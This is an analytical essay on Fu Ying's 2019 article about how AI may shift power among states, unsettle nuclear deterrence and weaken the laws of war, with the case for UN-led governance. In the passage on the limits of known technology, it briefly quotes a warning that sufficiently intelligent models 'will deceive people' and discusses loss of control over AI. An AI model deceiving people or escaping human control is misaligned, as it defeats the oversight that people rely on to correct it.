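# Fu Ying on how AI threatens international order and strategic stability

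## Fu Ying and the 2019 article

In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, published the article 人工智能对国际关系的影响初析 ("A preliminary analysis of the impact of artificial intelligence on international relations"). Fu argues that AI can change the international order by changing the distribution of power among countries and the norms they observe in dealing with each other. She recommends that states govern the technology together.

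### The author and her research centre

Fu spent most of her career as a diplomat. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then a vice foreign minister until 2013, and after that she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Before she turned to AI, she had also led a Chinese delegation in talks with North Korea over its nuclear weapons. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS publishes research, holds conferences and helps run Track 2 dialogues, talks between unofficial experts, often former officials, from countries whose governments may not be negotiating. One series, on military uses of AI, began in Beijing in October 2019. Fu and the retired American general John Allen described it in an article for Noema Magazine,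 *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020).

It is unclear how far Fu speaks for the Chinese government. She published the 2019 article in an academic journal, and it does not bind any ministry. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, names her as a key figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety and advises the government at home. She is probably close to official thinking, with more freedom than a serving official to try out ideas.

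Fu's colleagues at CISS were worried about the international order before AI became the centre's subject. In December 2018 CISS brought together more than 40 Chinese scholars and business representatives near Beijing to discuss relations with the United States. According to the first issue of the centre's bulletin, *国际战略与安全研究简讯* (2019), participants thought that rivalry between great powers, gaps in the rules and weaker American leadership had brought the order to the edge of a major transformation. They also expected the United States to rebuild the power structure and the system of rules in its own favour. The two halves of Fu's article also deal with power and rules, but the pairing is too common to show that the article grew out of this meeting. The bulletin does help explain how AI came in, as a new force acting on an order that people around her already thought unstable.

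### Publication

The Chinese text appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) dates the text to 10 April 2019 and quotes from an English translation by Brian Tse and Jeffrey Ding. It also cites a 2019 CISS edition, the first in a series of reports on strategy and security. CISS published its own English version, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations*, on 20 February 2020. This was the first issue in the centre's series of English reports, and the second was about how young Chinese people see the risks of AI.

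The phrases "preliminary analysis" and "some thoughts" in the two titles suggest a first attempt to outline the subject, so it would be unfair to judge the article as a finished theory.

### Four terms

International order means the rules, shared values and institutions through which states manage their relations. China Daily reported at the launch of Fu's 2018 book that it discusses China's preference for an "international" order over a "world" order. In Chinese usage, "international order" usually refers to the United Nations and its rules, and "world order" to a system led by the United States. So when Fu writes that AI may change the international order, she does not necessarily mean an American-led order, and she would not necessarily regret every change.

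CISS translates 国际格局 as "international configuration", meaning how power is distributed among the major states and how those states relate to one another. Both can change without anyone amending a treaty. In an October 2019 essay, *Navigate Through Changes and Embrace a New Era*, Fu calls what seems to be the same thing "world structure". She writes that after the Cold War the United States was the only superpower and tried to build a unipolar world, but economic globalisation then produced a more diverse one, in which a single superpower coexists with many other powers.

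International norms are written or unwritten standards of conduct that states accept. Of these, the laws of war matter most to Fu's argument. Norms can decay without any change in the balance of power, for instance if every major army stops observing the same restraint at about the same time. It therefore makes sense to treat power and norms as separate routes by which AI could threaten international order.

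Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. The Chinese scholars Ding and Jiang (2025) treat these two parts separately in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI. Crisis stability holds when neither side believes during a confrontation that it would do better by firing first, and arms-race stability holds when neither believes it must keep building weapons to stay safe. One can exist without the other, since rivals with well-protected arsenals may feel no urge to shoot in a crisis but still add missiles for decades.

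Strategic stability falls mostly under power, because it depends on the weapons states hold and what those weapons can do. Arms-control agreements also help to maintain it, so it falls partly under norms and is not a third route.

### The argument step by step

According to CISS's one-sentence summary of the article, AI will affect the international order "by influencing the international configuration and norms". The full reasoning has four steps.

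1. AI changes the distribution of power among states. Fu believes, for example, that a technological lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield.
2. AI changes international norms, including the rules that restrain states in war.
3. The international order rests on both power and norms, so a technology that changes both will change the order.
4. States therefore need common rules for AI.

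Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, given what "order" means. The main difficulty is step 4, which does not follow from the other three. If AI gives a large advantage to whoever leads in it, a government that expects to lead has a reason to avoid common rules, at least until its lead is secure. To get from "AI will change the order" to "states need common rules", Fu needs a further premise, such as that every major state stands to lose more from unrestrained competition than it could gain by winning.

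She came close to stating that premise in November 2019, on a panel at the New Economy Forum in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In the Chinese text of her remarks, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020), she recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, before they accepted arrangements for restraint and coexistence. She then asks whether the world needs an even greater crisis to find the right path. This argument from shared danger works to the extent that both governments believe in the danger and consider it worse than coming second.

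The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association cites Fu several times and agrees that the military use of AI urgently needs a legal framework. But it compares the competition in algorithms to the Cold War arms race and thinks an agreement to control algorithms is unlikely, given the state of relations between the major powers. This doesn't contradict Fu's claim, which is about what states need to do. But step 4 is much less useful to a diplomat if states won't do it.

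The outline also treats power and norms separately, but history suggests that a shift in power can decide who writes the norms. The Italian economist Giancarlo Elia Valori, who divides the subject in the same way in Modern Diplomacy's *Artificial Intelligence and the New World Order (I)* (2023), discusses several older technologies. War chariots, from about 1700 BC, changed who held power from Egypt to the Yellow River. Cheap iron weapons later allowed ordinary infantry to defeat the elites who fought from chariots. Nuclear weapons strengthened the victors of 1945, who then set the rules for everyone else, including the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, the content of the "common rules" in step 4 will depend heavily on the outcome of step 1, and countries without much AI of their own have reason to ask how widely shared those rules will be.

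Another Chinese writer, Feng Shuai, divides AI's effects differently, into three levels, in *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*. At the first level, AI enters particular fields such as military planning and directly alters the balance between states. At the second, which is domestic, AI raises the value of capital and lowers that of labour, and large companies and top scientists gain influence inside each country at the expense of traditional political power. At the third, the international system changes because the countries in it have changed. Fu's two routes can accommodate some of this, since changes in a country's wealth or inequality also make it stronger or weaker. But Feng's domestic level adds the possibility that the international system could end up with different kinds of actors in it, which a reader who watches only the ranking of states would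 notice late.

### The limit to known technology

Early in the article, Fu writes that discussion of AI and international relations can only cover "the AI technologies and relevant applications that we know of". She describes these as combining computing power, algorithms and data, and as based on deep learning, a method in which layered networks of simple units find patterns in large amounts of data. According to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, she also suggests that the discussion should not focus on technologies or capabilities that may come later.

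Writers at the time usually sorted AI into three kinds, and Fu limited her discussion to the first. Narrow AI does one sort of task, such as recognising speech. Artificial general intelligence would match human beings across all sorts of tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), the English version of her forum remarks, Fu called superintelligence "still a far reach for mankind", but acknowledged that AI had already overtaken people in some areas under specific conditions.

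Fu's focus on narrow AI was common. Feng also confines the analysis to narrow AI, and gives reasons. Deep learning produces a "black box", meaning that the designer of a model does not know which patterns it has found. Feng concludes from this that general AI is very unlikely to emerge from existing methods, and adds that an American government council expected general AI to take several decades. The inference looks weak now, because not knowing how a system solves a problem is little evidence of how many problems it will be able to solve.

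There was a decent case in 2019 for leaving out general AI and superintelligence. Diplomats can negotiate about drones and targeting software because those exist and people can say what they do. Negotiating about a hypothetical mind is much harder, and talk of one can distract from nearer problems. But leaving them out means the article treats AI only as an instrument that somebody holds. Its argument can cover which state gains from the instrument and what rules should govern its use, but not loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

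Fu limits the article's scope by both method and capability. The leading AI systems of 2026 still fit the limit on method, since they rely on deep learning, data and computing power, but they now exceed the limit on capability. Some later advances are still narrow. Fu's recent essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, mentions a system that discovered new antibiotic structures and an AI pilot that beat experienced fighter pilots in virtual combat, each of which does one kind of work. But a single general-purpose model can now translate a treaty, write software and prove new mathematical theorems, whereas Feng expected developers to need a separate product for each domain.

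The old three-part classification of AI does not help much in placing such models. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association defines general AI as having "an autonomous consciousness", but we can see that a model is no longer narrow without settling whether it is conscious.

The first step of Fu's argument still holds and is, if anything, stronger, since more capable AI should shift more power. Her assumption that states remain in charge of what they have built is harder to apply to such systems. In a passage about armies, Fu warns that without an understanding of military AI as a whole, the measures states adopt could become "a new Maginot line", after the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. Rules that cover only the AI of 2019 could fail in the same way.

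Leading Chinese scientists have since taken up the subject that the article set aside. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that three of CnAISDA's leaders, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns against building such systems and so has a motive to collect such statements, but Yao warned bluntly that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Fu now writes that the idea of machines turning from tools into partners, or even competitors, is no longer science fiction.

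## How AI could shift power and unsettle nuclear deterrence

### A lead in AI and the battlefield

Fu's argument about power starts with war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) summarise her expectations in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of how AI changes the form of war. She expects that war may enter an age of intelligent machines, in which the fighters, the concepts of operation and the ways of winning all change. Swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, may become the main way of fighting. This fits her belief that a lead in AI will quickly become an overwhelming advantage. Yet in a passage that the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quotes, she writes that there is "still a great deal of uncertainty" about how far and in what form AI will affect military affairs.

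The view that AI's effect will be overwhelming is hard to fully reconcile with the view that nobody knows how large it will be. Fu has good grounds for the modest claim that AI will matter in war, but "quickly" and "overwhelming" are closer to assertion. To justify them, she would need to show that a country can turn good research into large numbers of working weapons, that the weapons still work when an enemy jams and deceives them, and that rivals can't soon copy them or find a cheap counter.

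Jia and Wang supply some of the missing reasoning, starting with how hard it is to replace losses. The American F-22 fighter took about 15 years to go from a prototype's first flight to initial service, and training one fighter pilot takes around five years and 3 to 11 million dollars. A country that loses such aircraft and pilots in a short war will not replace them before the war ends. But engineers can copy a trained AI system onto every new drone, so the country pays for most of the training only once.

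They then describe how modern militaries depend on a few key nodes, such as command centres, air bases, aircraft carriers and early-warning aircraft, and how a whole force can fail once it loses enough of them. A drone swarm that shares information has no single centre, so it can keep fighting after losing some of its drones. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so three times as many drones of equal quality have nine times the strength. AI also speeds up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American air force officer John Boyd described. A side that completes this cycle much faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists.

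This is a decent argument that AI will make armed forces better, but Jia and Wang do not conclude that it will make one of them dominant. They call AI an "enabler" of the forces that countries already have, and deny that it begins a new era of war as the shift from mechanised to computerised war did. Their evidence also consists of a few striking cases, though they warn other scholars against generalising from such cases. It comes mostly from exercises and simulations, such as a 2020 contest in which an AI system beat an American air force pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights.

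Other researchers give reasons to doubt that AI will shift power quickly. Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, a forecast for the following decade, expected AI to set off a new arms race without fundamentally changing the military balance for the time being. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, judged that China could not soon catch up with the United States in military AI, partly because of American restrictions on technology. But they thought China could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or combining its existing equipment in new ways. They still described China as a growing military challenge to Taiwan and the region. So the United States has led for years without gaining an advantage that its own side would call overwhelming.

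### Wealth, companies and the countries left behind

AI can also shift power through the economy. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association expects AI to raise productivity, alter supply chains and widen the gap between developed and developing countries. A richer state can afford more weapons, research and computing power, and can offer its allies more. Economic growth shifts power more slowly than winning a battle with drones, but it is probably a safer basis for the first step in Fu's argument because it requires no assumption about how a war would go.

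Which country gains power from AI depends on whether inventing the technology matters more than using it widely. In her remarks to the 2019 forum in Beijing, Fu said that the United States led in AI innovation, and that China came next and did especially well at using the technology on a large scale. She discussed China's wide practical use of AI again at the Paris AI summit, in remarks published as *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025). If wide use matters more, China may be doing better than a ranking of the best models would suggest.

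*Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn* (Zeng, 2025) gives some support to the second view by comparing AI with railways and nuclear technology. Railways had many civilian uses and affected war by making whole armies more capable, while nuclear technology had fewer civilian uses and entered war as a weapon in its own right. AI looks much more like railways, so the advantage may go to the country that works AI into its factories, supply lines and headquarters, even if another country trained the best model.

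A country that neither invents AI nor uses it widely loses, whichever of the two brings more power. In a later article, *智能武器*, Huang (2020) predicts that intelligent weapons will widen the gap in power between North and South. This could be the largest change in the international configuration. The United States and China can each copy or offset much of what the other does, while a poor country facing either of them has far fewer ways to respond.

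Private firms own much of the technology, which further complicates the argument because Fu's battlefield claim concerns a lead held by a state. Feng expected large companies to gain influence inside each country. Cai Cuihong, in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?*, an article on whether rising and established powers must drift towards war, also thinks that AI gives non-state actors a larger role. Cai argues that AI strengthens states in the traditional way, through military and economic capacity, but that supply chains, shared dangers and international communities of engineers tie the rivals together. Cai calls this "symbiotic competition", in which the United States and China compete hard but would lose much by cutting ties.

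A dispute in 2026 helps show how much power an AI company has. Jiang (2026), in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the American company Anthropic insisted that its language model, Claude, should not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The US government then required the agencies concerned to phase out the company's products. Anthropic could refuse to supply a capability on the government's terms, but the government could turn to other suppliers. A state with several strong AI companies can cope with such a refusal, while a state that relies on one foreign supplier would be in a much weaker position. Even in the United States, a national lead in AI does not automatically become available to the armed forces.

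### How AI could affect nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither can expect to gain by firing first. Fu predicts "an algorithm race between AI powers", which is relevant to arms-race stability. Other writers give more detailed accounts of how AI could weaken deterrence.

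Countries protect many of their nuclear missiles by hiding them on mobile trucks or in submarines. Satellites and drones collect far more images and signals than analysts can review, and AI could pick out the few that matter while they are still current. Luo Xi, whose 2019 article Jia and Wang discuss, argues that better surveillance could weaken a rival's ability to retaliate and that autonomous weapons could increase the advantage of striking first. Que Tianshu and Zhang Jiteng, also in Jia and Wang's survey, add that AI could improve missile defence. These effects compound, because a defence that could not stop a hundred missiles may be able to stop the five left after a first strike.

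Luo also worries that AI systems that help commanders make decisions could shorten the course of a war and so make escalation more likely. Leaders considering nuclear retaliation need time to check a report or telephone the other side, so the faster decision-making that helps an air force win a dogfight is dangerous in a nuclear crisis. James Johnson, an English-language author whom Jia and Wang also cite, likewise treats AI as a threat to strategic stability.

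Huang's 2020 article adds that intelligent weapons will bring new risks to the everyday management of nuclear forces. One likely risk is false alarms. No great power has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so developers have to rely on tests and simulations to train a warning system. Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. A system that examines 1,000 unusual events a year and misreads one in a thousand as an attack will raise about one false alarm a year, perhaps for decades without a true one. The danger from these alarms depends on whether the officers on duty still feel free to disbelieve the system.

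Huang also links nuclear danger to conventional war. A country that leads in intelligent weapons may be more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons, while a country that expects to lose may turn to smaller, tactical ones to regain the initiative locally. This complicates Fu's first step, because if she is right that one side could gain an overwhelming advantage in conventional war, the losing side would have a stronger reason to use nuclear weapons.

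### An illustration with 100 launchers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem of finding missiles. A state has 100 mobile launchers. A rival searches for them and then strikes. For simplicity, the strike destroys every launcher the rival has found and no others.

| Share of launchers located | Launchers lost | Launchers left | Launchers needed at the start for 40 to survive |
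|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 800 |

Raising the share of launchers an attacker can destroy from 60% to 95%, an increase of just over half, cuts the surviving force to an eighth. Each additional percentage point also removes a larger share of the survivors. For a state with 100 launchers, going from 60% to 61% destroys one of the 40 remaining, while going from 94% to 95% destroys one of the last six.

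The state being searched does not know which row applies to it, because its rival will keep secret how well it can search. Suppose the state's planners think there is a four in five chance that the rival can find 60% of its launchers and a one in five chance that it can find 95%. On average, a comfortable 33 launchers would survive. But a planner whose job is to guarantee retaliation will look at the bad case, in which only five are left and missile defences may stop some of their missiles. To be sure of 40 survivors, the state would have to build 700 more launchers. More cheaply, it could scatter its launchers at the first sign of a crisis, allow local commanders to fire without orders from the capital, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. The state could take any of these steps even while its rival can still find only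 60% of its launchers, and the last two make false alarms and misunderstandings much more dangerous.

Even if an attacker could find 95 of a rival's 100 launchers, the remaining five could still destroy several cities, so a sane government would have little reason to launch a surprise attack in peacetime. The attacker would also have to locate the launchers at nearly the same moment, because one that satellites saw an hour ago may have moved. Decoys would make this harder: if the defender added 300 convincing dummies, a search with the same 95% success rate would turn up 380 apparent launchers, 285 of them fake. AI could therefore frighten the defender long before it made a first strike workable, in which case it would damage arms-race stability more than the basic logic of deterrence. In a severe crisis, though, when each side already expects war, the defender's precautions could look to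 the rival like preparations to fire.

### The dispute among Chinese scholars

Jia and Wang think the nuclear worries are mostly wrong, largely because of physics. AI can only interpret the signals that sensors receive, so better software will not help if a radar or satellite does not detect a missile. A drone with conventional explosives cannot destroy a hardened silo. Drones lack the range to hunt down every launcher in the mountain tunnels of a large country, and a limited number of underwater drones cannot find and sink every missile submarine in the open ocean. Drones also cannot intercept long-range missiles once their engines have burned out, because the missiles fly too fast. Since enough weapons will survive and get through, no great power has a motive to strike first. A state confident that its weapons will survive and get through also does not need launch on warning, so AI will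 not shorten the time its leaders have to decide.

Much of this holds up well. Jia and Wang, like Fu, considered only narrow AI, but the limits on sensors and range do not depend on AI being narrow. Jia and Wang also cite the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who make the related point that missing data and deliberate deception hamper tracking.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that the same drone would both find and destroy a launcher. AI could search for launchers and leave the attack to ordinary nuclear missiles, which Jia and Wang themselves consider more effective than drones against silos. They also ask whether a rival could find every launcher, which is a demanding test. As the example shows, a state may change its behaviour well before a rival can do that. They treat China's small arsenal, then about 290 warheads, as a sign of how survivable China thought its weapons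 were. China has since enlarged its arsenal considerably, which makes that inference harder to draw today, although missile defence and many other factors besides AI could explain the growth.

Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI makes peace between the great powers more secure. In their view, China and the United States already deter each other without nuclear weapons, because each can wreck the other's key military nodes. They argue that AI makes these attacks more effective while carriers, air bases and large radars remain vulnerable, so both sides have even more to lose from a war. This seems to me the least convincing part of the article, if deterrence works as they say it does in the nuclear case. Nuclear deterrence is stable because enough weapons survive a first strike. Without nuclear weapons, the forces that would retaliate depend on the nodes that a first strike destroys,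 which gives each side a reason to go first. Jia and Wang suggest that drone swarms might survive to strike back, but only as a long-term possibility.

They also acknowledge a danger that blurs their distinction between conventional and nuclear war. They quote Zhao Tong and Li Bin, who imagine American underwater drones following Chinese submarines in a crisis. Because the drones would threaten both attack submarines and nuclear missile submarines, China could not tell whether the United States was targeting its nuclear deterrent. Even if the United States could not destroy the whole Chinese fleet, China might respond forcefully, and the Americans might mistake the response for aggression.

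Cai (2019) examines national AI strategies in *The Shaping of Strategic Stability by Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These strategies include American documents that treat new technology as a way to preserve military advantage. Cai also considers how a framework for strategic stability should include AI. On this approach, the intentions that governments announce are part of the problem regardless of how hard submarines are to detect, because a rival that reads about plans to stay permanently ahead will prepare for the possibility that they succeed.

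Ding and Jiang are the most alarmed. They argue that American military AI could prompt pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation in a crisis. In the longer term, they expect it to start an arms race in intelligent weapons, make the technology harder to control and leave each side knowing less about the other's capabilities. They blame US policy for this, and in the English abstract of *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025) they accuse Washington of allowing AI to extend from conventional into nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority.

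The mechanisms they describe do not depend on which state uses AI. If China became better at finding American submarines, American planners would worry in the same way. Ding and Jiang recommend global rules and cooperation with the United States, but they also recommend that China greatly strengthen its own ability to fight with AI. That may be prudent for China, but it is also how an arms race continues, because each government regards its own programme as a response to the other's.

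### What recent events support

An article in China-US Focus describes AI as central to both countries' military modernisation plans and as a new arena of competition between them. It rejects the idea that AI is merely a "catalyst for conflict". Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of China's forces, which are supposed to be basically modern by 2035. Together with the American government's dispute with Anthropic, this is good evidence that both governments expect AI to add to their power, and it fits Fu's prediction of an algorithm race. It is much weaker evidence that whoever leads will gain an overwhelming advantage, because a government can invest heavily out of fear of falling behind.

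The gap is wider for nuclear forces. Ding and Jiang's warning that AI is moving into American nuclear weapons matters a great deal if the systems will influence warnings or decisions to fire, and much less if they only schedule maintenance. Neither their warning nor the competition in conventional weapons proves that anyone can reliably track mobile missiles or submarines. Jia and Wang's claim that second-strike capability survives is therefore still more likely to be right for large nuclear powers. But Ding and Jiang are probably right that arms-race stability is already under strain, because planners only have to take the possibility of such tracking seriously for that to happen.

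Some countries may also be more afraid than others. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, proposes sorting AI relations between countries by how high the risk is and how easily people can recognise it. The cases include military modernisation and the control of nuclear risks. Qi argues that when countries disagree about how serious a risk is, they also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. In the launcher example, a rival that knows its search finds only 60% of the launchers may see no need for talks or restraint, while the state that fears the figure is 95% is already building more missiles.

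## How AI could weaken the rules of war, and the case for UN governance

The second way AI could damage the international order, according to Fu, is by weakening the norms that states observe when they fight. This could happen even if AI left the balance of power unchanged. Three principles of the laws of war matter most here. Distinction requires soldiers to tell military targets from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians is likely to be excessive compared with the military gain. Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association asks whether these principles will apply to AI weapons and whether such weapons need rules of their own.

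The principles assume that a person makes the judgement. A Chinese perspective on the law, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), describes how AI could restrict or even remove human intervention in strategy, the organisation of battle and tactics. Experts disagree about whether civilians would be worse off. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) set out both sides in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a CISS report on efforts to govern military AI. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield thinks that flaws in recognition technology prevent machines from telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Others reply that a machine does not attack civilians out of emotion and aims better than a human operator. Both could be right about different weapons, since a system that shoots down missiles at sea encounters far fewer civilians than one that hunts for armed men in a town.

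Better recognition would not solve everything. *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI weapon that attacks troops stationed near a dam. The troops are a lawful target, but the dam collapses and the flood kills people downstream. To avoid this, the weapon would have to predict the flood and weigh the deaths against the value of destroying the garrison, which is much harder than identifying a soldier.

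### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The Association asks whether an AI weapon, its manufacturer or its user should be accountable for the damage it causes. Punishing a machine would achieve nothing, so the choice is among people and institutions. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy tanks and it destroys a bus instead. The commander chose a lawful target and had test results showing that the drone worked. The programmers knew nothing about the battle, and the manufacturer sold a product that had passed the army's tests. A war crime normally requires intent, or at least knowledge of what will happen, and none of them had either.

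This gap concerns only the criminal guilt of individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it can still owe compensation for the bus. Human crews also make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. But every copy of a drone can have the same fault, and a government can more easily pass off recklessness as a malfunction. Zhu, Feng and colleagues describe a worry that states in an arms race will loosen their safety limits and even accept untested systems. States could close much of the gap by requiring a named officer to approve a weapon's targets, area of operation and time limit, and by making it an offence to deploy a weapon without proper tests.

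### Wars that cost the attacker only machines

AI could also make wars easier to start. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2019), Gill describes how a war that risks only "mangled metal and fried computers" appeals to politicians. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. AI does not alter that ban, but it could reduce the fear of losing soldiers, which has helped keep governments to it.

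How much that fear shrinks depends on the opponent. A country that sends only drones to the front still puts its own cities at risk if its opponent has long-range missiles, but it may risk very little by attacking a much weaker neighbour. The countries that gain least from AI economically would therefore also lose most if wars became less risky to start.

The evidence so far is thin. Zhu, Feng and colleagues discuss the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan turned to drones after its ground attack stalled and then gained the upper hand. This shows that drones can help win a war that has already begun, not that they tempt governments to begin one. Zhu and Su mention a case that points partly the other way. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone, which crashed into the Black Sea, and neither government responded with force. Backing down might have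 been harder if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Unmanned machines may encourage pilots and governments to take more risks but also make each clash less likely to grow into a war.

### Two meanings of sovereignty

The Association also asks whether a state is responsible when its AI weapon violates another state's sovereignty. Suppose a patrol drone misreads its position and crosses a border. Its government should be held responsible even if nobody gave the order, since otherwise any government could send drones across a border and blame the software. But the neighbour has only minutes to decide whether it is facing an attack, well before legal responsibility is settled. The Association lists identifying an imminent attack among the problems that still need work.

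Chinese officials often use sovereignty in a broader sense. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. It also says suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Such rules could protect a small country from foreign interference, but they could also help a government suppress criticism, because each government would decide for itself what counts as disinformation.

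### Six principles and China's Initiative

Fu wants to govern military AI without relying on states to give it up. In *China-US relations*, an article on calls by Chinese and American experts for international norms, Zheng quotes Fu as saying that, with the weaponisation of AI considered inevitable, "we need to find an appropriate governance path". CISS, the centre she founded, proposed six principles: well-being, security, sharing, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. According to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, CISS admitted that the principles were still vague and abstract, and that experts from different countries would need time to find the most they could all accept.

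The Association had already counted more than 40 sets of proposed ethical guidelines for AI by mid-2019, and it cites the scientist Zeng Yi's finding that none covered more than 65 per cent of what the others proposed. How much six more headings add depends on what they would oblige a state to do. The middle column below gives one reading of those obligations, and the last column gives the closest passages in the Initiative, which China issued in October 2023.

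| CISS principle | What it could require of a state | Closest passages in the 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Turn down uses of AI that harm people, even when they are profitable | AI should increase "the wellbeing of humanity" |
| Security | Test systems, keep control of them and withdraw those that fail | Testing according to risk, with AI always under human control |
| Sharing | Give poorer countries access to technology and training | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology and help for developing countries |
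| Peace | Limit AI weapons and refrain from using them for aggression | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially from major countries |
| Rule of law | Apply existing international law to AI and answer for violations | Respect for relevant international law, with clear lines of responsibility |
| Cooperation | Exchange information about risks, including with rivals | Exchange of information, and talks on an international institution within the UN framework |

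The overlap is extensive but is weak evidence that Fu or CISS shaped the Initiative. A Chinese government committee had published its own eight principles, the *新一代人工智能治理原则*, in June 2019. Two phrases from that document recur word for word in the Chinese text of the Initiative. One makes the common well-being of humanity the aim of AI, and the other makes the security of society and respect for people's rights and interests a precondition. Chinese officials and scholars shared a vocabulary that any of them could have drawn on.

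On trade and technology, the Initiative goes further than the six headings. In it, the Chinese government opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". American restrictions on selling advanced technology to China are an obvious target. Apart from a call to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, the Initiative contains only one sentence about military use, and it does not mention autonomous weapons. In a separate statement on military AI, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that states must follow the UN Charter and that AI must not become a tool for invasion or hegemony. Governments seldom describe their own wars as invasions or bids for hegemony, so this rule restrains them only if someone else can judge whether they have broken it.

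Some of the aims conflict, too. The government wants developers to share AI under open-source terms, but it also wants to keep AI from terrorists. A developer can't withdraw the copies of a powerful model once people have downloaded it. Sharing a system that plans attacks would undermine both security and peace, though sharing one that reads medical scans is fairly safe. Neither list includes a rule for deciding which principle takes priority.

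### What the United Nations would do

The Association wants states, humanitarian organisations, civil society and companies to cooperate under UN leadership. China is more cautious in the Initiative, where it supports "discussions" about establishing an international institution. Neither the Association nor the Initiative proposes giving a UN body power to inspect laboratories or punish violators. The UN was already discussing some of these ideas. China Daily (2023) reported that at the Security Council's first open meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador presented five principles for governing the technology, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity.

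The best reason to use the UN is its membership. Zhu and Su examine three other arrangements: the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), those of the G20 (a group of large economies), and the Global Partnership on AI. Members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, are at the core of all three, while China and Russia take part only in the G20 principles. Rules for military AI that leave out the Chinese and Russian armed forces would miss much of the problem. The UN includes both countries, as well as the poorer countries that are more likely to face AI weapons than to build them.

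China has its own reasons for preferring the UN. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) calls Beijing's efforts to shape AI norms largely self-serving, and says they aim to help China catch up in the technology and export illiberal values. This is a fair warning about particular clauses, such as the one on disinformation, but a poor reason to reject the UN, because the United States also uses international forums to spread its preferences, and in a UN negotiation each side can at least object to the other's clauses. Zhu and Su quote Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, who praised the OECD principles for reflecting the values of like-minded democracies.

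### Verification and the temptation to stay unbound

An inspector can count missile launchers, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a human order before it fires. The owner could also change the software an hour after the inspector leaves. The Association quotes Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects "persistent problems in defining technologies and monitoring compliance". Zhu and colleagues add that a state could tamper with an enemy's data so that its own military sites appear civilian. Even if states outlawed this, they would need a way to prove it had happened.

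These difficulties are a serious objection to a treaty that limits what software a state may own, but a weaker one to rules about conduct. Investigators check whether an army spared hospitals by examining them afterwards, not by inspecting the army in advance. At a 2023 summit on military AI in the Netherlands, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described a similar shift from controlling technology towards defining responsible behaviour. States could also require each weapon to record who activated it and what it attacked. An army could forge these records, but it would be difficult to keep thousands of forgeries consistent with satellite images and witness accounts.

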